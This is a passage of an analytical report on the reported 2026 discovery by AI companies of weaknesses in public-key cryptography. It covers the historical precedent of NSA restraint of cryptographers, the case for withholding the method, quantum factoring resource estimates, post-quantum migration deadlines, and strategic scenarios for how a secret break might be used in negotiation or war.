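The NSA has tried to restrain outside cryptographers before. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing cryptographic research could break arms export laws. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman and two of his students were due to speak at a conference that October. On the advice of Stanford University's lawyers, Hellman gave the students' talks for them, because prosecution would have harmed them more at the start of their careers. At MIT, the inventors of RSA had offered their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. The university held back thousands of copies until its lawyers were satisfied, then mailed them in December.

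In 1978 the US government used a law on secret inventions to order two inventors, George Davida and Carl Nicolai, not to discuss devices they had tried to patent. It withdrew both orders within months, after public protests.

Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, then tried to persuade researchers to cooperate. In 1981, a panel of academics and officials agreed that researchers should voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them, though Davida, a panel member, dissented. Some researchers sent papers, the agency asked for few changes, and the arrangement faded away. When the NSA objected in 1989 to the publication of a paper Ralph Merkle had written at Xerox, the programmer John Gilmore posted it on the internet.

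The NSA lost this dispute, and the public-key methods it had worried about went on to protect online commerce. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian made a similar argument about the new proposals when he told Reuters there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees and thinks a government largely can ban this kind of mathematics in practice.

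The precedent supports Soghoian over a span of decades, but it is weak evidence about a delay of a year or two. Conditions have also changed in the government's favour. In 1977 a graduate student could make the crucial discovery with a pencil, and it could be distributed by post. The leading AI models of 2026 belong to a few companies that want good relations with Washington. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it should make such decisions. Another difference is that the researchers of the 1970s wanted to publish ways of protecting messages, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding ways of attacking them.

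### How long to withhold the method

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers can move faster than defenders. Researchers found simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days of seeing the first, and someone who reads a published attack might have a working program as quickly. Banks, hospitals and government departments will need years to replace their public-key systems. Publishing now would expose many people who could not protect themselves, and the details would help them little because the remedy is the same whichever public-key system is weak.

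Because of that remedy, withholding the method also does less harm than it usually would. Defenders can replace weak encryption without knowing its flaw if someone trustworthy tells them what to use instead.

Foreign governments, however, have to take that advice from the NSA, which promoted Dual_EC. The companies' statement that the new standards are unaffected is reassuring, but those governments cannot test it. The NSA told Britain and has not published a list of other allies it has told. Most allied governments and companies use the same algorithms as the Americans, so an ally that was not told could reasonably suspect that the United States is reading its messages while it replaces its equipment. Even the French First Army, which was fighting on the same front as the Americans, protested for months about estimates it could not check.

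The risk of theft is an argument for disclosure as well as for secrecy. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that Anthropic and OpenAI remained vulnerable to state hackers. The companies have since said that they have tightened security around their most capable models. If hackers steal the method anyway, secrecy protects them, because without a detailed warning potential victims do not know which systems to replace first.

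Outside checkers could solve part of this problem, and the Review Group is the obvious candidate. It has no official powers, but it examines results under embargo and tells the public what they mean, so that journalists and companies do not have to rely on the AI company's own account. Its first statement on 30 November shows that this can work. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) also asks AI companies to share their failures, including which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. This information would give a spy little to work with, but it would be valuable to the public because a system that survives a month of attacks by the best models deserves more trust than one that nobody has tried to break.

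The Review Group can judge only what companies choose to show it, and the joint statement of 5 December mentions no outside review. Telling more people also makes leaks more likely. *Nature* ran its story ten days after Anthropic shared the lattice results. That is discouraging, though people may guard a secret that could do real damage more carefully than a paper that is about to be published.

Outsiders can check a secret attack without seeing it. The Review Group could generate test keys and ask the companies to recover them. If the companies succeeded, the Group would know that the attack worked, and the largest key they could recover in a month would give an idea of how dangerous it was. The companies may be unable to recover full-size keys, which would also be useful to know.

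Some secrecy about the method is therefore justified for now, but it needs a limit. A commitment to publish by a certain date, or at the first sign that someone else has the method, would give slow organisations a deadline and reduce the temptation to keep the weakness for spying. Neither the companies nor the government has announced such a commitment.

### Whether to stop looking

Withholding a method and halting the research are separate decisions, and the case for the second is weaker. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that companies should disclose dangerous results carefully. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing down the discoveries themselves. She argues that ciphers have become strong through decades of open attack, and that nobody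 can confine mathematics to one country or a handful of laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval on 5 December. If Reuters is right, both had already stopped the work she was defending. They also said that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. A full pause would end those tests, so customers might be the first to discover that a new model can break a cipher. The NSA's proposed limits on customers are meant to prevent that, but they would also hinder defenders, as existing safeguards hindered the CryptanalysisBench researchers.

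A pause is also useful only for as long as the companies observing it stay ahead of others. If the reported dates are right, OpenAI reproduced the October result a month after Anthropic had stopped. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese models that anyone can download to make the same discoveries after six to nine months. Mowshowitz guesses about twelve. Counting from October 2026, these estimates give a range of April to October 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have replaced their own systems by the middle of that range, but few other organisations will be ready.

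Mowshowitz thinks even a short delay could be worth having if the consequences of a break are bad enough. But he points out that AI keeps improving during the pause. Each new model makes the remaining weaknesses easier to find, so several ciphers might fail in quick succession when somebody resumes the search. He expects that if China found a break first, it would use it quietly for spying and avoid visibly disrupting the internet. The United States would then be like the German navy in 1943, with losses that it could explain in other ways. If the companies continued the research under tight security, defenders would at least have a chance to learn of a weakness before a rival used it.

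## Could quantum computers or slow migration recreate the advantage?

Outsiders do not know how Anthropic and OpenAI's weaknesses work. By contrast, the method for quantum codebreaking has been public since the mathematician Peter Shor published it in 1994, but nobody has yet built a machine that can run it on real keys. A government could gain an advantage by building that machine in secret. It could also store other people's encrypted messages, wait, and later read those from whoever was slowest to change their encryption.

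### What Shor's algorithm does

Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 55, start with 12 and keep multiplying by 12, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 55. The remainders are 12, 34, 23 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length four. The number halfway through is 34, and its square leaves a remainder of 1. So 55 divides 34² − 1, which equals 33 × 35. The number 33 shares the factor 11 with 55, and 35 shares the factor 5. (Some starting numbers fail, and the user then tries another.)

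For a 2,048-bit RSA number, the pattern is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so a row of them can represent a combination of all the steps in the sequence. One run calculates the remainders for the whole combination, but reading the result directly would give just one remainder at random. Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere like waves, so that answers that don't fit the pattern's length mostly cancel out. The reading then gives a clue to the length, which an ordinary computer uses to find the length and then the number's factors. AI agents helped to write a computer-checked version of this argument, which *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) applies to 2,048-bit RSA and the elliptic curve P-256.

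An elliptic-curve private key is a number k, and the public key is the point Q = kP, which is k copies of a published point P added together. The sum aP + bQ stays the same if a rises by k and b falls by 1. This too is a repeating pattern, and finding it reveals k. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are about as hard for ordinary computers to break, so a quantum computer needs far fewer operations to break one.

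Symmetric ciphers such as AES have no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, searches through keys in roughly the square root of the number of steps a classical search needs, which cuts the search for a 128-bit key from 2^128 steps to 2^64. But each step has to run the whole cipher, and the steps must run in sequence. At a thousand steps a second, the search would take about 585 million years. A million machines would be only a thousand times faster, because Grover's algorithm loses efficiency when machines divide the work. Using 256-bit keys brings the search back up to 2^128 steps.

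### The shrinking machine

In most designs, engineers assume that qubits make about one error in every thousand operations, but breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes billions of operations. They therefore combine many physical qubits into a single, more reliable logical qubit. As Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* explains, extra qubits repeatedly check whether their neighbours still match, which shows where an error probably happened without reading the contents. Engineers can't simply copy a qubit's contents and take a majority vote, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

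The estimated size of a quantum computer that could break 2048-bit RSA has fallen quickly. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that it would need 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, using the same assumptions about hardware, though the calculation would take days instead of hours. His method uses approximate arithmetic on many small numbers, so the machine never has to store the whole RSA number. It also packs idle logical qubits more tightly and needs less space to prepare the special states that the hardest operations use up.

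Three more teams published estimates in 2026. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), a Google team, described an attack on elliptic curve cryptography in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, designed a machine that moves single atoms with laser beams. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, used a type of superconducting qubit that strongly resists one of the two main kinds of error.

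| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | About 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues | 2,048-bit RSA | About 102,000 | 97 days |
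| Pappalardo and colleagues | 2,048-bit RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | About an hour |

Only the first three rows assume similar hardware. The cat-qubit figures assume each qubit can go about a hundred years without the error it is designed to resist, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit went only an hour without that error, the RSA attack would need about 45,000 qubits. The Google team also warns that a machine with fewer qubits may be harder to build. It thinks half a million qubits in a flat grid, each connected to four neighbours, may be more feasible than 100,000 with complicated long-range wiring.

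Google's attack needs at least 1,200 logical qubits and 70 to 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations, and existing machines are much smaller. Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that teams had run error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms, and had trapped 6,100 atoms without computing with them. In November, Quantinuum and JPMorganChase made 12 logical qubits from 97 physical ones and ran 2,132 two-qubit operations, according to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026). Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms, but its method detects errors without correcting them, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a calculation on 70 error-corrected logical qubits, the most in any of these reports.

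Reliability is also far too low. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum reached a failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, per round of error checking for a single logical qubit that was only storing information. Google's design would run 1,200 logical qubits for up to 23 minutes at a million rounds a second, which gives about 1.7 trillion chances to fail. The failure rate would have to be millions of times lower. That gap is easier to close than its size suggests, because once the physical qubits are good enough, adding more of them to each logical qubit reduces errors very quickly.

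### Could someone build it in secret?

Babbush and colleagues think outsiders may get little warning before a quantum computer can break real keys. They expect progress to come in jumps, so once a design has overcome its scaling problems, it might soon go from breaking a 32-bit toy key to breaking a real 256-bit key. They also expect developers to publish less as their machines become valuable, and latecomers to catch up partly by stealing designs. They suggest that the first sign of a working machine might be stolen cryptocurrency instead of an announcement.

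A government that wanted intelligence would have good reason to leave the cryptocurrency alone, because theft would reveal the machine, while decrypting recorded messages would leave no trace. Hiding the machine's construction would be harder than hiding its results, because the field is small and rivals would notice if its leading specialists stopped publishing or changed jobs together. Taking over a company's nearly finished machine would attract less attention than starting from nothing. A secret lead of a year or two is plausible, but a ten-year lead would require a government to be very far ahead of every public laboratory.

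The first machines could also decrypt very little traffic. One machine that took 20 minutes per key could break about 26,000 elliptic-curve keys a year, while the atom-based design could break about 36. Modern websites normally agree on a new key for each connection, so the owner would need a separate run for almost every recorded conversation and would have to choose targets, such as an embassy's link to its capital. A long-lived signing key might be worth more than any conversation, because breaking it once would let the owner forge software updates until the victim replaced the key.

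### Proving an attack without revealing it

Google's team withheld the design of its attack, although it had published earlier designs in full. It argued that publishing the details now could help attackers, but that the public still needed to know how small a quantum computer could carry out the attack. To convince sceptics, the team published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check its claim without seeing the design.

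1. *Commit.* The team published a hash of its secret circuit, the list of operations for adding two points on the curve. It could not change the circuit afterwards without changing the hash.
2. *Test.* A program used the circuit itself to generate about 9,000 random test cases. The team could not easily choose convenient ones, because any change to the circuit would have changed the tests.
3. *Prove.* The program checked the circuit's size and its answers. Special software then produced a short proof that the program had run correctly, which anyone can verify.

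The proof covers the size and accuracy of the circuit, but not the estimate of half a million physical qubits. It also doesn't show that anyone can build the machine. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to use the same technique to prove that they have an attack on current cryptography, if a program can test the attack or an important part of it.

Secrecy preserved Google's lead for only about seven months. Its circuits needed either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million resource-intensive operations, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million operations. By October, Pappalardo and colleagues, who knew only how good the hidden result was, had openly described an attack that used 1,462 logical qubits and about 58 million operations.

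### The dates for migration

The remedy for both quantum computers and the new weaknesses is migration, which means replacing RSA and elliptic-curve systems with post-quantum ones. In 2024 NIST published the main replacements, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. An organisation first has to find everywhere it uses the old methods, including in equipment it bought. It then has to update, test or replace each one without cutting off anyone who has not yet migrated.

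Matishak and Martin report the deadlines in President Trump's executive order of June 2026. The White House budget office's instructions also require agencies to remove as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030 (White House, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). The US Department of War set its own dates in its strategy. NIST finished its timetable in October, and Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) describes the changes from the draft.

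| Who | What should happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Migrate their own systems, the critical ones first | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Migrate, as it recommended in March 2026 | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Use post-quantum key agreement in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Use post-quantum signatures in those systems | 2031 |
| US military | Support post-quantum methods, then use them | End of 2030, end of 2031 |
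| Users of NIST standards | Treat RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size as deprecated | After 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Finish migrating | 2035 |

The two AI companies had planned to take several years longer. Their hurry is informative because they know what the weaknesses are, but they also run modern software that they can update themselves. A ministry with twenty-year-old equipment could not move as fast even if it knew as much about the weaknesses.

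Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* identifies a gap between the two sets of American rules. Ordinary federal systems follow the executive order, while national security systems follow the NSA's rules. In an agency that runs both, each side may leave a shared component for the other to migrate.

### The NSA's December guidance

The NSA's notice of 2 December 2026 came a month before a deadline in its existing rules for national security systems, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA told operators to list the algorithms they use and to look particularly for unapproved ones, including every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521. The unapproved curves therefore include P-256 and Curve25519, the most widely used on the internet.

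As a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet, the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root keys, the keys used to verify all the others, and 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment. Larger RSA keys add much more protection against ordinary computers than against quantum computers. By the usual estimates, an ordinary computer must do about 65,000 times as much work to break a 3,072-bit key as a 2,048-bit one. Gidney calculated that a quantum computer would need 2,043 logical qubits instead of 1,399, and about three times as many operations.

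In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." Hurst (2026) was less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA. Those choices would probably have appeared even without a new attack. In *What do we do with keys?*, Garrett (2026) added that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm missing from the list is not necessarily insecure.

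Hurst and Garrett are right that the list alone cannot settle the question. Five days later, the New York Times reported an elliptic-curve flaw, which makes Valsorda's conclusion more likely. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and gave broader advice. He told people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, in a post reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The owner of a system should respond the same way on either reading, and eight large technology companies endorsed that response the same night in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

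### Fast websites, slow machines

Web browsing has migrated fastest. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that over half of the human traffic on its network used post-quantum key agreement. A few companies make most browsers and run a large share of the world's web servers, so they could change both ends of a connection with software updates that most users never noticed.

Signatures are well behind the new key agreement. Valsorda wrote in December 2026 that ML-DSA, a new signature scheme, was nowhere near as widely available. Signatures are also harder to migrate. A connection becomes safer as soon as it uses the new key agreement, but a device remains open to forgery while it trusts even one old root key, so most of the benefit of new signatures comes only when the last old key is gone.

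No comparable count seems to exist for private networks, factory controls, satellites or military radios. Hurst notes that operators of intelligence and command systems may have to keep equipment running for decades. Some devices have built-in encryption that can't be changed, so their owners can migrate only by buying new ones.

### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is already too late. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years it needs to migrate, and z the number of years until someone can break its present encryption. Its data are exposed if

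x + y > z

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a foreign ministry needs 5 years to migrate, its cables must stay secret for 15 years, and a break is 10 years away. Because 15 + 5 is greater than 10, some cables will become readable while they should still be secret. The ministry sends its last vulnerable cable at the end of 2031. That cable should stay secret until 2046, but anyone who recorded it can read it from 2036, ten years early. Cables sent at the end of 2026 become readable five years early, and even an immediate migration would not protect them. To protect every 15-year secret, the ministry would have had to finish migrating in 2021. A business that also needs 5 years to migrate, but whose data matter for only 3, would be safe, since 3 + 5 is less than 10.

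The American deadlines look generous by this test. If a federal system finishes migrating in 2035 and carries secrets that must be kept for 25 years, x + y = 34, so its secrets are safe only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2060.

The inequality is hard to use mainly because nobody knows z, the time until someone has a break, whether or not the public hears about it. For the systems affected by the unpublished weaknesses, z could already be close to zero for anyone who has the method and enough computers. Signatures are at risk only if y is greater than z, because signatures forged with an old key no longer work once that key is retired. This helps explain why the executive order allows an extra year for signatures.

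### What stays readable

Migration cannot protect a message that an eavesdropper has already copied, as the Soviet Union discovered with Venona. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic, but it has not named them or described what they take. Its warning is credible because storage is much cheaper than in the 1940s. A collector would still have to choose what to keep without being able to tell from the ciphertext which messages will matter in ten years.

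Some bitcoins cannot migrate either. A bitcoin's owner proves ownership with an elliptic-curve signature, and can move the coin to a post-quantum system only by signing with the old key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable, and the owners of many of them have probably lost their keys. These coins will stay exposed until the bitcoin community changes its rules or somebody takes them.

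States will migrate at very different speeds. Citizens of a poor country get post-quantum web browsing when their browsers update, but upgrades to their government's diplomatic links, identity cards and military radios depend on its budget and suppliers. A state may also hesitate to adopt standards that the NSA recommends, and wait for its own. Fewer experts would examine the state's own standards, and it would use its old encryption for longer.

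A connection can use only the encryption methods that both ends support, so a slow ally exposes its partners too. If a country that has finished migrating sends a report to one that has not, an eavesdropper may be able to read it. Anyone who could break the older encryption could therefore go on reading some governments' messages for years after losing access to those of the best-defended ones. Unlike the German navy, those governments would know of the danger, because the warning was public, but would be unable to remove it in time.

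### Could the new standards fail?

Moving quickly to new mathematics has its own risk, as SIKE shows. SIKE used maps between elliptic curves to let two parties agree on a key, and its keys were unusually short. In July 2022, after almost five years of review in its competition, NIST chose SIKE for a fourth round of study. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997.

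The main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, in which a repeated pattern lets a short key describe a very large grid of points. The pattern also gives attackers something to exploit, as the HAWK attack had already shown. Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 uses it too.

The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the lattice's basic blocks get larger. For example, an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps on blocks of size n would need 256^8, or 2^64, steps for n = 256 and 512^9, or 2^81, for n = 512. If the number of steps grew exponentially from the same starting point, doubling n would square it, to 2^128.

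These figures leave out other factors, which are enormous for this attack. The Review Group (CIRG) estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. By comparison, trying every 256-bit AES key takes 2^256 attempts. The attack's improvement applies as the block size n grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more blocks, so larger versions do not give the attack that advantage.

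Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient than structured ones. The Review Group considered this meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. It expects others to improve the new attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter at real key sizes. It recommended continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer could break today's systems than could break their replacements. It also advised using the highest security level that each application can support.

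Valsorda found the result reassuring, since it suggests that the AI companies have attacked the new standards and that this is the best they could do. That inference is fair but limited, because the companies have not published a full account of what they tried. Matthew Green had argued in July that AI codebreaking could hardly have come at a better time, because the world was already choosing new algorithms and AI could expose the bad ones before everyone depended on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). HAWK fits his argument, since its designers withdrew it before anyone used it. The argument weakens as the migration goes on, because each new installation makes a standard harder to abandon.

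### Two locks, and a way to change them

A hybrid system runs two methods of key agreement and mixes both results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. The most common one on the web combines X25519 with ML-KEM. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live connections, paired with X25519. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, any recordings of that traffic remained unreadable.

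The NSA had advised against hybrids for its own systems, apparently for simplicity, but it allowed them in December 2026. Valsorda attributes the change to the rush to get something installed. Under NIST's final timetable, manufacturers can also have hybrid key agreement officially tested.

If Curve25519 is among the weak systems, the common hybrid would still be as strong as ML-KEM, but it would no longer protect anyone against a flaw in ML-KEM. The Review Group therefore wants hybrids that draw on different mathematics and more standards to choose from. In 2025 NIST chose one suitable partner for ML-KEM, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices. Hybrids require extra data and computing time, which makes little difference on a laptop but can be a serious problem on a smart card.

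The Review Group and the NSA also recommend cryptographic agility, designing a system so that its owner can replace an algorithm quickly. An agile system keeps its algorithms in software that the owner can update, and lets the two ends of a connection choose a method that both support. If replacement is fast enough, y in Mosca's inequality shrinks from years to weeks, and a newly discovered break exposes far fewer new messages.

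When computers choose which encryption method to use, an attacker can try to steer them towards the weakest one. In the 1990s, American export rules forced companies to offer deliberately weak 512-bit keys. In a 2015 scan cited by Pappalardo and colleagues, 8.4% of the million most popular websites still accepted them. An attacker positioned between two computers could make both use those keys and then break them. For the same reason, organisations that install ML-KEM will also need to switch off the old methods.

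## Would a secret break decide a conflict today?

Slow migration may leave a rival's messages readable for years, but reading them may not be enough to win a war. Several writers on AI and security argue that AI could suddenly give one state a decisive capability. A secret break seems a natural candidate, though their arguments are mostly about other capabilities.

### Wonder weapons and slow adoption

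The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead large enough for its holder to take complete control of the world, and he thought an AI that rapidly improved itself might provide one. He lists hacking among the abilities of such an AI, but not codebreaking. His historical examples suggest that ordinary leads are short. In six races between the superpowers, for technologies such as the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile, the runner-up took between one month and five years to catch up.

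Jim Mitre of RAND warned a US Senate subcommittee about "wonder weapons", drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. His example in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is an AI so good at exploiting flaws in a rival's computer defences that one cyberattack would leave the rival unable to strike back in kind. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* mentions other common examples, such as an AI that makes a battlefield or a hidden nuclear arsenal fully visible. Codebreaking could help with these, since a decrypted order might show where a missile launcher is going. But an attacker who can read a network's traffic cannot necessarily get into the network, let alone shut it down.

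Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) treat cyberattack mainly as a way to keep any state from dominating the others through AI. They argue that if a state seemed about to do so, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects by hacking them or even bombing data centres, and that this threat deters everyone. A saboteur might learn where to strike from decrypted messages, but codebreaking would again play only a supporting part.

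Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies the rise and fall of great powers over decades. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions. According to the University of Oxford's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, his book applies this theory to American and Chinese competition over AI. Mitre partly agrees, since he thinks that in military history the advantage has gone to the state that can adopt a technology over the one that makes the breakthrough.

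A broken cipher is not a general-purpose technology, so Ding's evidence cannot show whether a break would win a particular war. His evidence is more relevant to defence, because a country protects itself against a break by getting new encryption into every ministry, bank and radio, which is the kind of slow, wide adoption he studies.

### What has changed since 1942

| | 1942 | Today | Effect on the value of a break |
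|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Each side had its own | Both sides largely use the same ones | The owner is exposed too |
| Other ways in | Captured codebooks, agents | Hacked phones, servers and suppliers as well | Lower |
| Keys | One day's settings opened a whole network | Usually a new key for each connection | Lower, unless keys are cheap to break |
| Military systems | The Allies broke them directly | Often separate, with keys that staff deliver | Lower |
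| Traffic | About 4,000 Enigma messages a day at Bletchley's peak | Billions of connections, with AI to sift them | Higher |
| Replacement | Weeks or months | Days for a browser, decades for some equipment | Higher against slow users |

Britain could read Enigma without depending on it for its own messages. A state that can break elliptic-curve cryptography today probably uses it too, so it has to replace its own systems, and rivals may notice it hurrying to do so. But states do not all use the same curves. China's elliptic-curve standard, SM2, uses a different curve from common Western ones such as P-256. A general attack on elliptic curves would probably work against SM2, but an attack that exploited a special feature of P-256 might not.

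Hackers can often get the same information without any cryptanalysis. In 2020 Russian hackers hid spyware in an update to network software made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, including several US government departments, and nobody noticed for about nine months. The hackers had got into the system that built the software, so the company signed the update itself and they did not have to forge a signature.

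A break is therefore worth only what it adds to hacking. It can add a good deal, because an eavesdropper who never enters the rival's machines leaves no trace on them. It also lets the eavesdropper decrypt old recorded messages, which the rival may have deleted before a hacker gets in.

AI has changed the third link of the chain, understanding, more than the others. A wartime codebreaking unit needed linguists for every message it wanted to use, whereas a modern agency can have a model translate and index everything, then search for messages that mention a particular ship. That makes it worthwhile to decrypt traffic that nobody would previously have had time to read.

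### Reading and forging

Unlike an eavesdropper, a forger has to send something to the victim. A forger with a recovered signing key can pose as a commander, a bank or a software company. Forgery can directly cause damage that reading messages cannot. For example, a single false update could disable every router that accepts it.

The false update remains on the victim's machines, but it is ambiguous evidence. Marc Stevens recognised Flame's method because the calculation had left marks in the forged certificate, but a signature made with a recovered private key looks exactly like a genuine one. The manufacturer would know it had never issued the update and would probably suspect that someone had stolen the key, as the German navy suspected captured keys. It might then switch to a new key of the same type, which the attacker could also break. A second forgery would be much harder to blame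 on theft, especially if the new key had never left a tamper-resistant device.

### A year of a rival's telegrams

Suppose a state can break elliptic-curve key agreement and uses it to read a rival foreign ministry's traffic for a year.

1. *Intercept the message.* In 1942 a good aerial could pick up radio signals from another continent. Most embassy traffic now travels by fibre-optic cable, so the eavesdropper needs access to a cable, a telephone company or a satellite link.
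2. *Break it in time.* Say each embassy agrees on a new key with its capital once a day, and each key costs $10,000 to break. Reading one embassy for a year would cost $3.65 million, and reading a hundred would cost $365 million, which a large agency could afford. At $1 million a key, it would have to choose one or two embassies. If the ministry also encrypts its telegrams with symmetric keys that couriers deliver, the break achieves nothing.
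3. *Understand it.* AI can sort a year of telegrams, but it cannot find plans that the diplomats never knew. Tokyo did not tell its embassy in Washington about Pearl Harbor.
4. *Act on it.* Negotiators can learn the least that a rival will accept. In 1921 Yardley's bureau found that Japan would settle for six tons of large warships for every ten American tons, and the American delegates held out for that ratio.
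5. *Leave the rival unaware.* A hard bargain looks like ordinary skill. There is no sunken supply ship to explain.

The attacker's weak points are its access to the cable and the resources it needs to break each key. If it can manage both, it could keep reading the telegrams for a long time, because using the information would do little to expose the break. That could decide a negotiation. To decide a war, the telegrams would have to contain something that the attacker could not learn otherwise and was strong enough to exploit, such as a rival's readiness to abandon an ally.

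### Forged updates on the first day of a war

Now suppose the attacker has recovered the signing key of a company whose routers are used in the rival's ports, railways and government offices. The first step in the chain is different here, because the attacker has to deliver a message instead of intercepting one.

1. *Reach the devices.* The attacker must take over the company's update server or a part of the network between that server and the routers. Many sensitive military networks have no direct link to either, and their staff install updates by hand.
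2. *Break the key in time.* This is easier than with telegrams, because a signing key may stay in use for years. If it costs $100 million to break and a million routers trust it, the attacker pays $100 for each router.
3. *Understand the target.* The attacker has to know what each router does and what will stop working if it fails. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, names the difficulty of predicting effects as one reason why states have almost always used cyber weapons for limited, tactical purposes. The others are complicated secrecy rules and a shortage of experts. He expects AI to help mainly by relieving the shortage.
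4. *Act with other forces.* Broken routers come back into service, so troops have to exploit the confusion while it lasts.
5. *Leave the enemy unaware until the attack.* If the attacker plants false updates in advance on 20 networks, and each network has a 5% chance of noticing within a month, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 stay quiet for that month.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how hard the fourth step is. On the morning of the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe by sending destructive commands through the operator's management system. Ukrainian forces used the satellite service, but they had other means of communication and held Kyiv. The think tank CNAS (2025) judges that cyberattacks played a relatively modest part in the war, partly because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and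 thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to match attacks to a changing battle. CNAS thinks sufficiently capable AI could remove the delay.

A forged update would work on more kinds of equipment than the modem attack did. If everything went well for the attacker, it might paralyse transport and government for several days, which could be long enough to seize an island or an airfield. The defender would probably switch off automatic updates. That would stop further forgeries but also block genuine repairs, so the damage could last longer than the attack.

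### How long would a break last?

In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, describes the advantage of being first to use AI on software flaws as "significant but perishable". A simple formula gives an idea of how perishable a secret break might be. It can end because somebody leaks it, because somebody else finds it, or because the victim replaces the cipher for other reasons. If each has a steady yearly rate and they are independent, then

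average life in years = 1 / (leak rate + rediscovery rate + replacement rate)

A leak rate of 0.05 means one leak every 20 years on average. All the rates below are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Situation | Leak | Rediscovery | Replacement | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
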